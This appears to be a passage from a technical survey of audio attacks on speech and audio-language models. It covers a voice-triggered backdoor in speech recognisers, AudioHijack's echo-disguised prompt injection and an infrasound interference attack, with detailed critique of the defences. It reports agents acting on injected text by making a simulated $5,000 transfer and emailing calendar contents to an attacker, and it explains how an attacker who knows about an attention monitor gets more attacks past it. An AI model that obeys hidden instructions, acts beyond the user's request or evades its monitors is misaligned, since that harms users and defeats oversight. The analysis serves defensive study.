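Krčo, Dodd and colleagues showed in *You Are the Trigger* (October 2026) that a person's natural voice can trigger a backdoor in a speech recogniser. They first trained the recogniser to distinguish voices more sharply, then to produce the attacker's chosen output whenever it heard the target person. The attacker does not have to alter the recording or be present when the attack happens. The backdoor worked on 90.2 per cent of the target person's recordings with Whisper-medium and 97 per cent with Parakeet, a recogniser from Nvidia. Other people's voices triggered it in 1.7 per cent of recordings with Whisper-medium and 0 per cent with Parakeet.

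The preparation took only two minutes of the person's real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program, according to Antipov (2026), *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»*, a Russian news report on the study. In one test, 93.2 per cent of the target's transcripts from the altered Whisper-medium contained an added request to send $5,000. AI agents with access to a simulated bank then made the transfer in 47.9 to 82.3 per cent of cases, depending on the agent's model. The agents received only the text, so they could not tell that the person had never asked for the transfer.

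Antipov reports that the backdoor was less reliable for other people, with its success on Whisper-medium falling to about 50 to 68 per cent for some voices. The researchers tried only five voices in all. The attacker also needs access to the model's fine-tuning (additional training for a particular use). When the researchers fine-tuned Whisper-medium again on clean recordings, the backdoor worked at most 2.3 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio-language model, kept much more of the unwanted behaviour, so retraining is a promising defence for only some models.

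### AudioHijack: controlling the recording but not the request

Attacks on speech recognisers produce a false transcript. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues described AudioHijack, a system for making audio-language models act on an attacker's instructions. It is a form of indirect prompt injection. The attacker alters a recording that someone else gives to an assistant, but doesn't know what that person will ask or whether they will type or speak. The altered sound might come from an online video, a participant in a recorded meeting, or a web page where an agent automatically collects audio.

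AudioHijack makes the model begin its reply with words the attacker has chosen, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had done on a small scale in 2023. These words may be the whole attack, such as a refusal to help, or they may announce an action, such as a web search, and the model then carries on as if the user had requested it. An attacker could instead mix a spoken command into the recording, but the user might hear it, and some models don't follow spoken instructions. The researchers rejected giving the sound the same internal representation as a written command, because models represent sound and text too differently for this to work reliably.

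Models that use discrete audio tokens make the search harder. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so the search has no direction to follow. To calculate a direction, Chen and colleagues replaced the single entry with a randomised blend of all the entries, weighted towards the closest ones. A small change in the sound then changes the blend slightly, and the search can follow that change. The model itself still received the single nearest entry, as in normal use.

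A sound calculated for one request often fails on another. The researchers therefore searched for a change that made the chosen reply likely on average across 100 example requests, much as Li and colleagues had averaged over spoken sentences for VRIFLE. They also noticed that failed attacks received less of the model's attention. When a language model produces a word, it assigns weights to the earlier parts of its input that determine how much each one contributes. If W is the average weight on the altered recording, the search adds a penalty proportional to

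max(κ − W, 0)

The penalty pushes the model to rely more on the recording and less on the user's request, and it disappears once W reaches the chosen level κ.

The team tested each method separately on Voxtral-Mini, a small model from Mistral AI, to find out how much it helped. Attacks trained on a single pair of typed and spoken requests succeeded on 18 to 65 per cent of unfamiliar requests, depending on the behaviour. Training on many requests raised success above 77 per cent for every behaviour. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points when the attack was trained on a single pair, but only 1 to 14 when it was trained on many requests, so the variety of requests apparently mattered more. The attacker does not need a large collection, since 20 example requests were enough for a success rate of at least 64 per cent.

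### Hiding the change in an echo

The attack needs a fairly large change to control the reply, and added noise of that size would be easy to hear. Chen and colleagues shaped the change like reverberation instead. In a room, a microphone picks up the direct sound together with weaker, delayed copies reflected from the walls. The recording at time t is therefore

h(0) · x(t) + h(1) · x(t − 1) + h(2) · x(t − 2) + …

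where h(k) is the strength of the copy that arrives k samples late. This operation is called convolution. AudioHijack starts with the measured echo of a real room, divides the recording into short frames, and adjusts the values of h separately in each. It blends neighbouring frames so that there are no clicks, restores the original loudness, and penalises results that stray too far from the real room's echo.

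People notice added noise most in pauses and at frequencies the recording does not contain. An echo is made from the recording, so it is loud where the speech is loud and fades soon after the speech stops. An echo is also harder to filter out than a masked sound, because people can hear it but accept it as part of the room's sound.

With the echo method, the altered signal in speech recordings was about 850 times as powerful as the change, compared with about 160 times for the better of two methods that added noise. Music hid the change best. However, the researchers measured the echo method's change against a version that already had the room's natural echo, not against the original recording. The method's figures therefore leave out the added echo, which a person who knew the original might notice.

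The researchers call the result imperceptible, but they tested it without human listeners, using PESQ, a program that predicts how people would rate speech quality on a scale that ends at about 4.5. The speech with the echo scored 3.16, and the better noise method scored 2.23. The echo is clearly an improvement, but a score of 3.16 suggests that a listener could hear a difference when comparing the altered speech with the original. The victim normally hears only the altered version and has little reason to suspect a slight echo. A listening study like the one for SWhisper would show how often people notice it.

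People can hear a recording altered by AudioHijack, including the echo, but they are not supposed to notice that the echo controls the model. Much of the press coverage in May 2026, when the team presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, wrongly described the sound as inaudible. AInauten's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* refers to ultrasonic sounds. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją* refers to malicious frequencies that the human ear cannot register. The Independent's *Inaudible background sounds in videos could be used to hack smart speakers* (2026) has the same mistake in its title, and Futurism calls the audio completely undetectable to the human ear. AudioHijack uses no ultrasound, so a filter against ultrasound would not stop it.

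### What the success rates cover

The team tested 13 open models on ten target replies of five kinds: claiming to hear nothing, refusing a harmless request, stating a falsehood, giving a malicious link, and adopting a different persona. They tested each altered recording with 100 requests not used in its training, for a total of 13,000 trials. Three other language models judged whether each reply showed the intended behaviour. The average success rate ranged from 84 to 94 per cent, depending on the behaviour.

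The wider range of 79 to 96 per cent that the press repeated includes tests of a sixth behaviour, the misuse of tools, on the three models that could search the web, download files, read a calendar and send email. The hardest task was to read the calendar and then email its contents to the attacker. Ultravox did this 95 per cent of the time and Phi-4-Multimodal 83 per cent, but Voxtral-Mini only 59 per cent, because it often prompted the user to confirm before sending the email.

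The attack worked much less often on SpeechGPT than on the other models, with success rates between 15 and 42 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SpeechGPT's vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, which gives an attacker few ways to influence the input. The other two models that use discrete tokens have more than 16,300 each, and the attack worked on both. The explanation is plausible, but SpeechGPT differs from them in other ways. Testing one model with vocabularies of different sizes would settle the question. A small vocabulary also discards detail that a model might need to understand music or tone of voice.

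Most of the recordings were 15 seconds long. Longer ones contain more unaltered sound, which can weaken the attack. When the team altered 15 seconds of a longer recording for Gemma-3n, the smallest model, the attack made the model respond that it heard nothing 97 per cent of the time with a one-minute recording, but only 58 per cent with a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the success rate to 89 per cent. The team's hardware could not handle recordings longer than ten minutes, but an hour-long meeting would be a harder target.

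The calculation took between 32 and 107 minutes on two graphics processors, depending on the length of the recording. An attacker has to do it only once for each recording and target reply, and can then use the result against anyone who gives that recording to the same model.

### Commercial agents and Microsoft's reply

Chen and colleagues attacked three commercial voice agents, one hosted by Microsoft Azure and two by Mistral AI. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

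| Behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral AI) | Voxtral Small (Mistral AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Refusing a harmless request | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Stating a falsehood | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Giving a malicious link | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Adopting a persona | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Misusing tools | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

For the first two agents, the team had an open version of the same model. Voxtral Small is a stricter test because its language model is different and larger than that of the open Voxtral Mini, on which the team prepared the attack. The two models do share an audio encoder. The attack succeeded less often on Voxtral Small than on the hosted Voxtral Mini for every behaviour. The success rate fell most for the malicious link, probably because a single wrong character breaks it. All the figures in the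 table somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the team sent only examples that had already worked on the local model.

The attacks transfer to hosted versions of published models and, less reliably, to closely related models. The results therefore do not support Rzeczpospolita's broader claim that the attacks transfer to closed commercial systems without any trouble. El Español's *Susurros a la IA, la nueva técnica de hackeo* (2026) correctly notes that the team could not test the technique on closed models such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, because too little is known about how they are built. Chen and colleagues say that transfer between model families remains insufficient.

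In a statement to the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted by Futurism, Microsoft thanked the researchers and said the study tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It said that in practice developers often build models into applications, and that Microsoft offers them tools for adding further layers of protection. Mistral AI did not respond to the magazine.

Microsoft described the tests accurately. The team sent files through an API, the interface that programs use to reach a hosted model, and defined the tools itself, rather than attacking a finished product with its own safeguards. But many developers also use models through an API, and if a model follows hidden instructions, those developers have to provide all the protection themselves. In the quoted statement, Microsoft did not specify which of its tools would have stopped the attack.

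Sending the audio through an API also avoids the echo of a real room, which could disrupt the calculated echo. AI-Radar's *Voice AI Systems Under Attack* reports that the team also injected altered audio into a live voice chat, but the paper lists integrated platforms and real devices as future work. The attack therefore remains untested on a smart speaker that overhears a podcast, although several news reports opened with that scenario.

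### Five attempts at a defence

None of the existing defences was designed for this attack, so Chen and colleagues adapted several. They first put a warning in the model's prompt, with one example of a normal exchange and one of an injection. This lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most behaviours, though by more for refusals and malicious links. The recordings had been altered without the warning in mind, so an attacker who expected it might succeed more often. The 7-point figure applies only to this test, although Infobae and Rzeczpospolita apply it to defences in general.

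The second defence asked the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request. It caught 28 per cent of attacks and raised a false alarm on 4 per cent of normal recordings. It caught openly malicious replies more often, but almost never caught a false refusal or a claim by the model that it heard nothing, since both look like ordinary answers from a model that cannot help.

Two other defences relied on the fragility of adversarial examples. One hid some of the audio tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.85, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and its equal error rate was between 21 and 36 per cent, which is too high for an assistant in daily use.

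The other was WaveGuard, a 2021 detector that distorts a recording slightly and checks whether the output changes. A recogniser usually transcribes normal speech much the same way after mild filtering or resampling, while an adversarial example may lose its effect. Against AudioHijack, WaveGuard's AUC was below 0.6 with all four kinds of distortion. The researchers suggest that the distortions leave the echo largely intact. WaveGuard normally compares transcripts, but an audio-language model can word its answer in many ways, so the researchers had to compare the model's word probabilities instead. These probabilities vary even for normal recordings, so the adaptation may partly explain the poor result.

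AudioHijack works by drawing the model's attention to the recording and away from the user's request. The most successful defence was a simple classifier trained on the difference in attention between the two, measured throughout the model's layers. It caught 93 per cent of attacks, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct.

They then prepared new attacks with a lower κ, which draws less attention to the recording. The share of attacks caught fell to 69 per cent and the share of alarms that were correct fell to 90 per cent, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. An attacker who knows about the detector can thus get almost a third of attacks past it, instead of one in fourteen.

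| Defence | Result against AudioHijack |
|---|---|
| Warning examples in the prompt | Success fell by less than 7 points for most behaviours |
| Model checks its own reply | Caught 28% of attacks; 4% false alarms |
| Hiding some audio tokens | AUC 0.71 to 0.85 |
| WaveGuard's distortions | AUC below 0.6 |
| Monitoring attention | Caught 93% of attacks; 98% of alarms correct |
| Monitoring attention, attacker aware of it | Caught 69% of attacks; 90% of alarms correct |

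Monitoring attention is still the only one of these defences that would stop most attacks. A provider could combine it with measures that destroy the hidden change or limit what an assistant may do without permission. The provider would have to run the monitor itself, because monitoring requires the model's internal attention weights, and developers using another company's API normally receive only the model's reply.

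## Infrasound as interference with audio models, 2020 to 2026

In a 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues said that sound below 20 Hz is also inaudible and could be another way to attack speech systems. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) introduced a benchmark with tools for altering harmful spoken requests. One of these tools adds infrasonic or ultrasonic tones, according to Promptfoo, a company that tests AI applications. The first study devoted to infrasound and audio-language models appears to be an August 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues. Its attack made models much less accurate, but only in simulation.

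### Why infrasound can't deliver a spoken command

A microphone can turn ultrasound into speech because squaring two high frequencies produces their difference, which may lie in the speech range. Squaring a 10 Hz tone produces only a constant and a 20 Hz tone:

cos²(2π · 10 · t) = ½ + ½ · cos(2π · 20 · t)

Neither is near the frequencies of speech. Strong 10 Hz infrasound could also mix with a person's voice in the microphone and add faint copies of each voice frequency 10 Hz above and below it. That would make the voice rougher but wouldn't add any words.

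Infrasound also has too little bandwidth to carry speech. A signal between 5 and 20 Hz occupies a band 15 Hz wide, so about 30 numbers a second describe it completely, while telephone-quality speech needs about 8,000. An attacker might conceivably find a slow waveform that pushes a model towards one particular answer, but so far researchers have only shown that infrasound makes models perform worse.

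The defender has one advantage, however. Unlike an ultrasonic command, infrasound stays at its original frequency, where a filter can separate it from speech.

### How the waveform imitates speech

Zhang and colleagues' attack, Intermittent Low-Frequency Lockout, uses one fixed waveform between 5 and 20 Hz that switches on and off in a regular cycle. They built the waveform with 100 sample recordings and one open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, then used it unchanged on every test recording and every other model.

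The team chose the length of each burst using the attention weights between different parts of a recording, which are higher within a phrase than across a break. The program marks the places where attention across a boundary is weak, and the median distance between them is the burst length. This was a few seconds on all four open models the team measured.

The frequencies within a burst follow a pattern taken from speech. For each short window of a recording, the program calculates the spectral centroid, the average frequency weighted by strength:

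centroid = Σ ν · |X(ν)| / Σ |X(ν)|

Here |X(ν)| is the strength of the sound at frequency ν. The centroid is high for an "s" and low for an "oo". The program sorts the centroids into levels, counts how often each level follows each of the others, and finds the most probable sequence in which the level keeps changing. It then assigns each level a frequency between 5 and 20 Hz. The resulting waveform is a very slow imitation of the way speech alternates between dull and bright sounds.

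### What happened to the models

The team tested six models on answering questions about audio, recognising emotions, transcribing speech and translating English speech into Chinese. Each task used 100 recordings, except question answering, which used 100 each of speech, sounds and music.

| Model | Questions, clean | Questions, infrasound | Emotions, clean | Emotions, infrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
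| Qwen2.5-Omni | 73.3% | 61.3% | 47% | 8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 74.7% | 59.3% | 29% | 8% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 71.7% | 60.3% | 18% | 10% |
| Step-Audio 2 Mini | 70.0% | 56.3% | 75% | 8% |
| GPT-audio-mini | 61.0% | 50.0% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.7% | 58.3% | 40% | 12% |

Accuracy on questions about speech fell by an average of 21.5 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for other sounds and 8.5 for music. In translation, every model scored lower with infrasound than with any other kind of interference in the study.

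The emotion results need more caution. The test uses acted recordings of eight emotions, so guessing would be right about one time in eight. GPT-audio-mini did worse than that on clean recordings, so its fall from 9 per cent to zero is weak evidence of interference. Step-Audio 2 Mini's fall from 75 to 8 per cent is much stronger evidence.

Three models scored exactly 8 per cent under attack, which could happen if each gave the same answer to almost every recording. The team's measurements of a model's confidence are compatible with this. In the emotion task, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.82 to 0.02, but the average probability of the answer the model chose fell only from 0.82 to 0.78, so the model remained confident when it was wrong. Both averages were 0.82 on clean recordings, so the team apparently measured only recordings that the model had initially answered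 correctly. Any disturbance is likely to lower the average probability of the correct answer on such a sample.

The share of attention on the audio also fell, from 0.078 to 0.053 in the emotion task. AudioHijack, by contrast, took control of a model by increasing its attention to the recording.

Zhang and colleagues also added random noise and recordings of natural, mechanical and human sounds, all at the same average strength as the infrasound. Infrasound lowered accuracy on the questions by only 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points more than these noises did, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Infrasound is therefore attractive to an attacker because people may not notice it, rather than because it is unusually disruptive.

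The comparison also casts doubt on how important the waveform's design is. In a separate test on Qwen3-Omni, the designed waveform did more harm than random noise, a steady low tone or a smooth sweep, and the researchers concluded that its structure matters. But random noise, which isn't calculated from any model, also cut Step-Audio's emotion score by 63 percentage points. This makes it less surprising that the infrasonic waveform works on models it wasn't calculated from. Testing a plain 10 Hz tone on all six models would show whether the design adds much.

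### How loud was the interference?

To compare the kinds of interference, the team gave each one the same average strength, a root-mean-square (RMS) value of 4. The preprint does not give the scale of the samples, the level of the speech, or what happened if the mixture was too strong for an ordinary audio file, so it is unclear how much louder the infrasound was than the speech.

Audio software commonly uses a full scale of either 1 or 32,768. Suppose the speech has a typical RMS level of one twentieth of full scale.

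| Full scale | RMS of the speech | Interference compared with the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80 times stronger (38 decibels) |
| 32,768 | 1,638 | About 400 times weaker (52 decibels) |

On the first scale, the mixture far exceeds the maximum level an ordinary file can store. Software would either clip everything above that maximum, destroying much of the speech, or turn the whole mixture down, leaving the speech very quiet. On the second scale there is no clipping, but the random noise would be a barely noticeable hiss, which seems very unlikely to have cut Step-Audio's score from 75 to 12 per cent.

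Neither scale fits the listening test, in which participants rated the least noticeable audible kind of interference at 3.75 out of 7, where 4 meant slightly noticeable. Noise 80 times stronger than the speech would have been overwhelming. The preprint's value of 4 might instead mean four times the speech level, but its formula doesn't include the speech level.

Other researchers do specify how strong their changes are relative to the original sound. *SoundBreak* (2026), which studies disruptive audio attacks on models that take sound and video, reports that its attacks can succeed when the original sound is at least as powerful as the change. A similar figure for infrasound attacks would make their results much easier to judge.

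The missing scale also makes the measure of inaudibility harder to interpret. According to Zhang and colleagues, only 0.06 to 0.08 per cent of the waveform's energy lies above 20 Hz. If the infrasound had 80 times the amplitude of the speech, it would have 6,400 times the power, and 0.07 per cent of that would still be about 4.5 times the power of the speech. Most of this energy would probably lie just above 20 Hz, where human hearing is poor.

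### A 10 Hz tone in a 25-millisecond window

Both Qwen models in the study use the front end of the speech recogniser Whisper. Hugging Face's *WAVE-7B / preprocessor_config.json*, the settings file of a model that uses the Qwen2.5-Omni front end, specifies windows of 400 samples at 16,000 samples a second. Hugging Face's *zen-omni / preprocessor_config.json* gives the same values for Qwen3-Omni.

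Each window lasts 25 milliseconds, a quarter of a cycle at 10 Hz. The Fourier transform measures strength at multiples of 16,000/400 = 40 Hz, so it has entries at 0 Hz and 40 Hz but none at 10 Hz. Within one window, the tone looks like a constant offset with a slight slope.

Mintlify's *log_mel_spectrogram*, a description of Whisper's code, specifies Hann windows, which fade smoothly to zero at both ends and so keep most of the tone's energy in the lowest entries. The following values, calculated from the standard formula for a Hann window, compare the 10 Hz tone's strength at each entry with what an equally strong ordinary tone at that entry's frequency would produce. The range arises because the result depends on which part of the tone's cycle falls in the window.

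| Entry | Strength of the 10 Hz tone |
|---|---|
| 40 Hz | 0 to 9 decibels weaker |
| 80 Hz | 21 to 28 decibels weaker |
| 120 Hz | 34 to 46 decibels weaker |
| 200 Hz | 48 to 65 decibels weaker |
| 400 Hz | 67 to 89 decibels weaker |

The tone is strongest in the spectrum's 0 Hz entry, but that entry has no effect on the mel spectrogram. The mel bands are triangular, so a band that starts at 0 Hz has zero weight there.

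A tone 38 decibels stronger than the speech would drown it out at 40 and 80 Hz and could be about as strong as the speech at 120 Hz. From about 200 Hz upwards, the tone would be weaker than the speech as a whole. Most of the sounds that distinguish words are at even higher frequencies, so direct spillover is unlikely to explain the large losses.

Another possible explanation is the way Whisper limits the range of its spectrogram. Its code finds the loudest value and raises everything more than 80 decibels below it to a common floor. If infrasound raises that maximum to 38 decibels above the loudest speech, only about 42 decibels of range remain for the speech, and quiet consonants could disappear. This could happen even while the infrasound is off, because the code uses one maximum for the whole recording.

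The next step rescales every value by a fixed formula, (value + 4)/4, so the infrasound does not squeeze the remaining speech values closer together. Software can do more damage at an earlier stage if it turns down the whole recording to make room for the infrasound. Reducing the amplitude a hundredfold lowers the logarithm of the power by 4, so every speech value above the floor falls by 1 after rescaling. These values normally range from about 0 to 1, so the model would receive values unlike those it was trained on.

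These calculations show what could happen, but nobody appears to have measured it in the tested models. In the infrasound study, segments shorter than the team's chosen length had little effect. This counts against the floor as the main cause, because a short burst should raise the floor as much as a long one.

Neither Mintlify's description nor the copy of Whisper's code on Hugging Face includes a step that removes low frequencies. Some other front ends are more adjustable. For example, the audio converter for Google's Gemma 3n in the software library Keras lets developers set the lowest mel frequency and apply pre-emphasis, which subtracts a fraction of each sample from the next. With a typical fraction of 0.97, pre-emphasis weakens a 10 Hz tone by about 22 decibels relative to a 1 kHz tone.

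### Getting infrasound into a microphone

Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who plays infrasound while someone speaks to a model. In their experiments, they added the waveform to recordings digitally instead of playing it through a loudspeaker in a room and recording it with a microphone. They cite earlier work on acoustics to argue that the attack is physically possible.

Specialised equipment can produce infrasound. Park and Robertson (2009) built a compact rotary source and detected its signal 3.8 kilometres away. Asmar and colleagues (2018) used a portable rotary subwoofer to produce frequencies from 0.01 to 20 Hz in an ordinary room and measured how a smartphone microphone responded. How well a phone picks up infrasound depends on its sound inlet, electronics and software.

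A small loudspeaker is a much poorer source. For a cone of area S that moves a distance X in each direction, the peak sound pressure at distance r is roughly

p = ρ · S · (2πf)² · X / (2πr)

where ρ is the density of air. Because of the f², producing the same pressure at 10 Hz as at 1 kHz takes 10,000 times as much movement. A phone loudspeaker with an area of 1 square centimetre and a movement of half a millimetre would produce about 3 decibels at 1 metre, while conversation is around 60. Even a large subwoofer with a 30-centimetre cone moving 1 centimetre each way would reach only about 86 decibels. A small closed room can raise these levels, but most microphones respond less to infrasound than to speech, so the attacker would need more pressure to compensate.

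Very strong infrasound is audible. The threshold of hearing is about 79 decibels at 20 Hz and 97 at 10 Hz. Infrasound 38 decibels stronger than a 60-decibel voice would reach 98 decibels, so people would clearly hear its 20 Hz part and might barely hear the 10 Hz part. The attack could be inaudible if it works at much lower levels, but the preprint doesn't give enough information to tell.

The listening study also doesn't show whether a person standing near a powerful infrasonic source would notice anything. The 112 student volunteers gave the infrasonic recordings an average rating of 1.33 out of 7 for noticeable noise, compared with 1.17 for clean recordings. But they listened through headphones or ordinary loudspeakers, which may have produced hardly any of the infrasound. The ratings are still good evidence that someone who plays an altered file would notice nothing wrong.

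As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of this attack with a real source, room and microphone. Sadasivan and colleagues disrupted an audio-language model over the air, but with audible noise. Researchers could safely run a first check on infrasound using recordings from windy places or moving cars, which often contain a lot of it. They could compare a model's answers before and after removing only the frequencies below 20 Hz.

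### Why a simple filter ought to work

A high-pass filter lets high frequencies through and weakens low ones. A common type, the Butterworth filter, multiplies a tone of frequency f by

1 / √(1 + (c/f)²ⁿ)

where c is the cutoff frequency and n sets how steep the filter is. With c at 80 Hz and n at 4, the filter weakens a 20 Hz tone by 48 decibels and a 10 Hz tone by 72, but a 100 Hz tone by less than 1. Even if the 10 Hz tone began 38 decibels above the speech, it would end up 34 decibels below it.

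A filter like this should therefore restore most of the models' accuracy, provided that the mixture hasn't clipped before reaching it. Zhang and colleagues tested a form of low-frequency suppression and report that it recovered less accuracy than their own defence, but they show the result only in a chart and don't describe the filter. The filter may have been too gentle, or the mixture may have clipped first. This uncertainty is the most important gap in the study, because the attack would be a minor problem if a standard filter stopped it.

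A digital filter can't repair a recording in which infrasound has already overloaded the microphone or converter. To prevent the overload, a manufacturer would need an analogue filter before the converter, or hardware that tolerates stronger signals. Filtering also removes the deepest notes of music and some low rumbles, which a model may need in order to identify sounds.

### A guard that asks the user to repeat

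Zhang and colleagues propose a defence, Distributional Requery Guard, that checks a recording before it reaches the model. It builds a profile of the recording by adding up the strength of each frequency over its whole length and dividing by the total, so that loudness doesn't affect the profile. During training, a clustering program sorts these profiles into two groups, and the group with more energy between 5 and 20 Hz counts as disturbed. If a new recording resembles that group, the system asks the user to repeat the request. The model then receives both recordings and an instruction to rely only on what is clear and consistent between them.

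A developer can't base this check on the model's own spectrogram, because its entries are 40 Hz apart and none lies between 5 and 20 Hz. The check therefore needs longer windows.

The guard worked well on three of the four datasets. On the emotion dataset it caught every disturbed recording, but only 81 per cent of its alarms were correct. With equal numbers of clean and disturbed recordings, that means 23 false alarms per 100 clean recordings, compared with two or fewer on the other datasets. When the team trained the guard only on audiobook speech, false alarms on the emotion dataset rose to 69 per 100 clean recordings. Wind and ventilation noise could also trigger it.

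With a clean second recording, the guard raised average accuracy across the six models from 28.5 to 46.1 per cent. Much of this gain would be possible without comparing the two recordings. A system that discarded the first recording and used only the clean second one should score about 53.5 per cent, the equally weighted average of the clean scores for questions and emotions. The figures aren't exactly comparable, since the same calculation gives 32.6 per cent under attack instead of the reported 28.5. The researchers did not test the second recording alone.

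Giving a model both recordings can make its answers worse. When the team forced the guard to request repeats for clean recordings too, most scores changed little, but Qwen3-Omni's question-answering accuracy fell from 75 to 62 per cent. The guard probably helps by detecting the interference and requesting a repeat.

Asking users to repeat themselves helped less when the second recording was also disturbed. An attacker who leaves the source running could keep triggering these prompts, making the assistant tiresome to use, though the user would at least know something was wrong. If the hardware has not clipped the recording, filtering it first could avoid the need to ask.

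## What developers do before the model sees the input, 2025 to 2026

A filter can remove infrasound from a recording, but developers who want to add one need to know what else happens to the audio on its way to the model. The large providers' developer guides explain some of this processing. They describe resampling, channel mixing, noise reduction and resizing, mostly as ways to save money or improve the model's answers, but some of these steps also block attacks and others remove evidence of them.

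### What the audio guides describe

Google's *Audio understanding*, a guide to sound input for its Gemini models, lists 13 accepted formats. Google combines all the channels of a recording into one and downsamples the result to "16 Kbps". The guide doesn't describe either step as a protection.

The figure of 16 Kbps is ambiguous because it is a data rate, not a sampling rate. In *About gemini audio input*, a post on Google's developer forum, woodstick asked whether it meant 2,000 samples a second at 8 bits each, and the person who replied wasn't sure. That reading is unlikely, since it would remove everything above 1 kHz and make speech hard to understand. gemini_ex's *Gemini.Live.Audio*, the documentation of an independent software library, gives 16,000 samples a second at 16 bits for Google's live interface, or 256 kilobits a second. The difference affects security because sampling at 16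 kHz only removes frequencies above 8 kHz, while compressing to 16 kilobits a second would also discard fine detail that some hidden signals need.

OpenAI accepts live audio at 24,000 samples a second or in two telephone formats. Developers can turn on noise reduction, which filters the sound before it reaches the model and the voice-activity detector, a program that decides when someone starts or stops speaking. OpenAI says this can reduce false detections and help the model perceive the input. Microsoft's *Voice live API reference* also lists noise reduction, along with echo cancellation, which removes the device's own loudspeaker output from the microphone signal.

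Noise reduction and echo cancellation are unlikely to stop an ultrasonic command. Noise reduction is designed to keep speech, and the command is already speech by this stage, so the filter might even make it clearer. Echo cancellation would probably not remove the command even when a phone attacks itself, as in the first version of NUIT. A standard canceller subtracts the signal sent to the phone's speaker, which in this attack is near-ultrasound. That signal doesn't contain the speech, which forms in the microphone.

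Mixing audio channels into one removes the differences between microphones that EarArray uses to detect ultrasound and that can also reveal a laser. Sounds that are equal and opposite in two channels cancel out when software adds them, so the mix may differ from what a listener hears in stereo. A detector should therefore examine both the separate channels and the mix.

OpenAI's live models take audio directly, and a separate recogniser produces the optional transcript. OpenAI warns that the transcript may differ from the model's interpretation and may arrive after the reply has begun. A sound designed to steer the model could therefore leave the transcript looking normal, and a developer who checked only the transcript would miss it. Checking the transcript before the model replies also makes the user wait.

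### What the image guides describe

Developers limit picture size mainly to control cost. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide to image input for Claude, the model uses one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels. Anthropic shrinks pictures that exceed a model's size limit. A screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels becomes 2,576 by 1,449 for newer models and 1,456 by 819 for most older ones. If software did this by copying some pixels and discarding the rest, it would keep about 45 per cent of the original pixels in the larger version and 14 per cent in the smaller one. The larger version would therefore give an attacker fewer discarded pixels in which to disguise a hidden picture.

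Developers can have Anthropic reject an oversized picture instead of shrinking it. Trail of Bits recommended a similar measure to prevent scaling attacks, but Anthropic's guide offers the option because resizing changes the coordinates that a program needs to click on buttons accurately. Anthropic also publishes code that calculates the exact size of the resized picture, so developers can shrink pictures themselves with a safe method and check the result before sending it.

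OpenAI's newer models shrink images less by default. GPT-6 Astra normally keeps a 12-megapixel photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels at full size, while GPT-5.4 by default reduces it to about a fifth of its pixels. By OpenAI's formula, the full-size version uses about 14,100 tokens and the reduced one at most 3,000. Keeping the picture at full size avoids the scaling attack but makes it nearly five times as expensive to process. Developers can reduce that expense by sending a smaller version made with proper averaging.

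Both companies say that their models don't receive a picture's metadata. That closes one route for pictures sent directly to the model, although an agent could still read the metadata with another tool. The only step that OpenAI's image guide describes as a safety measure is blocking CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. This step limits what users can do with the model and isn't aimed at hidden instructions.

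| Documented step | Stated purpose | Effect on hidden signals |
|---|---|---|
| Combining audio channels (Google) | None given | Removes differences between microphones |
| Noise reduction (OpenAI) | Better speech detection and model performance | May weaken added noise; keeps hidden speech |
| Shrinking large pictures (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Limits on size and token use | Can reveal hidden text if done badly |
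| Rejecting oversized pictures (Anthropic, optional) | Accurate coordinates | Avoids scaling by the provider |
| Ignoring image metadata (Anthropic, OpenAI) | None given | Blocks instructions in metadata |

The companies may run other, unpublished checks on their servers, but developers can't rely on these and have to plan without them.

### One recording, step by step

A user might upload a stereo recording of a meeting, sampled 48,000 times a second, and ask an assistant to summarise it. The recording may contain any of the hidden signals described so far.

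The developer's program first has to decode the file, which may itself be an attack. A malformed recording can exploit a bug in the decoder, and a small file can unpack into one large enough to exhaust the server's memory. The program should run the decoder in isolation, with limits on time and memory, and accept only the formats that users need. This protects the server, but the decoder still reproduces any hidden command as accurately as the rest of the file.

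Next, the program checks that the declared sampling rate, number of channels and length match the data. Mistaking 48,000 samples a second for 16,000 would make the recording play at a third of its speed and turn a 21 kHz tone into a 7 kHz one. If they match, the program saves a copy of the original for detectors that need high frequencies or separate channels.

Before reducing the sampling rate to 16,000 samples a second, the program must filter out everything above 8 kHz to prevent aliasing. The filter doesn't affect speech that the microphone has already recovered from ultrasound.

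A second filter removes low frequencies that the task doesn't need. For speech, a cutoff around 80 Hz should remove most infrasound if the recording hasn't clipped. The program should apply this filter before adjusting the volume, so that infrasound doesn't affect the adjustment. Narrower filters quickly become a problem because, as the VRIFLE tests showed, they also cause errors on normal speech.

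The program can then compress and decompress the recording to disrupt calculated sounds, and run its detectors on both the original and the final version. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes two checks based on transcripts. One transcribes parts of a recording separately and compares the results with a transcript of the whole. The other, MVP-EARS, compares transcripts from several recognisers. A sound calculated for one recogniser may produce different transcripts, but a clearly spoken hidden command should produce the same words in all of them and so pass the check.

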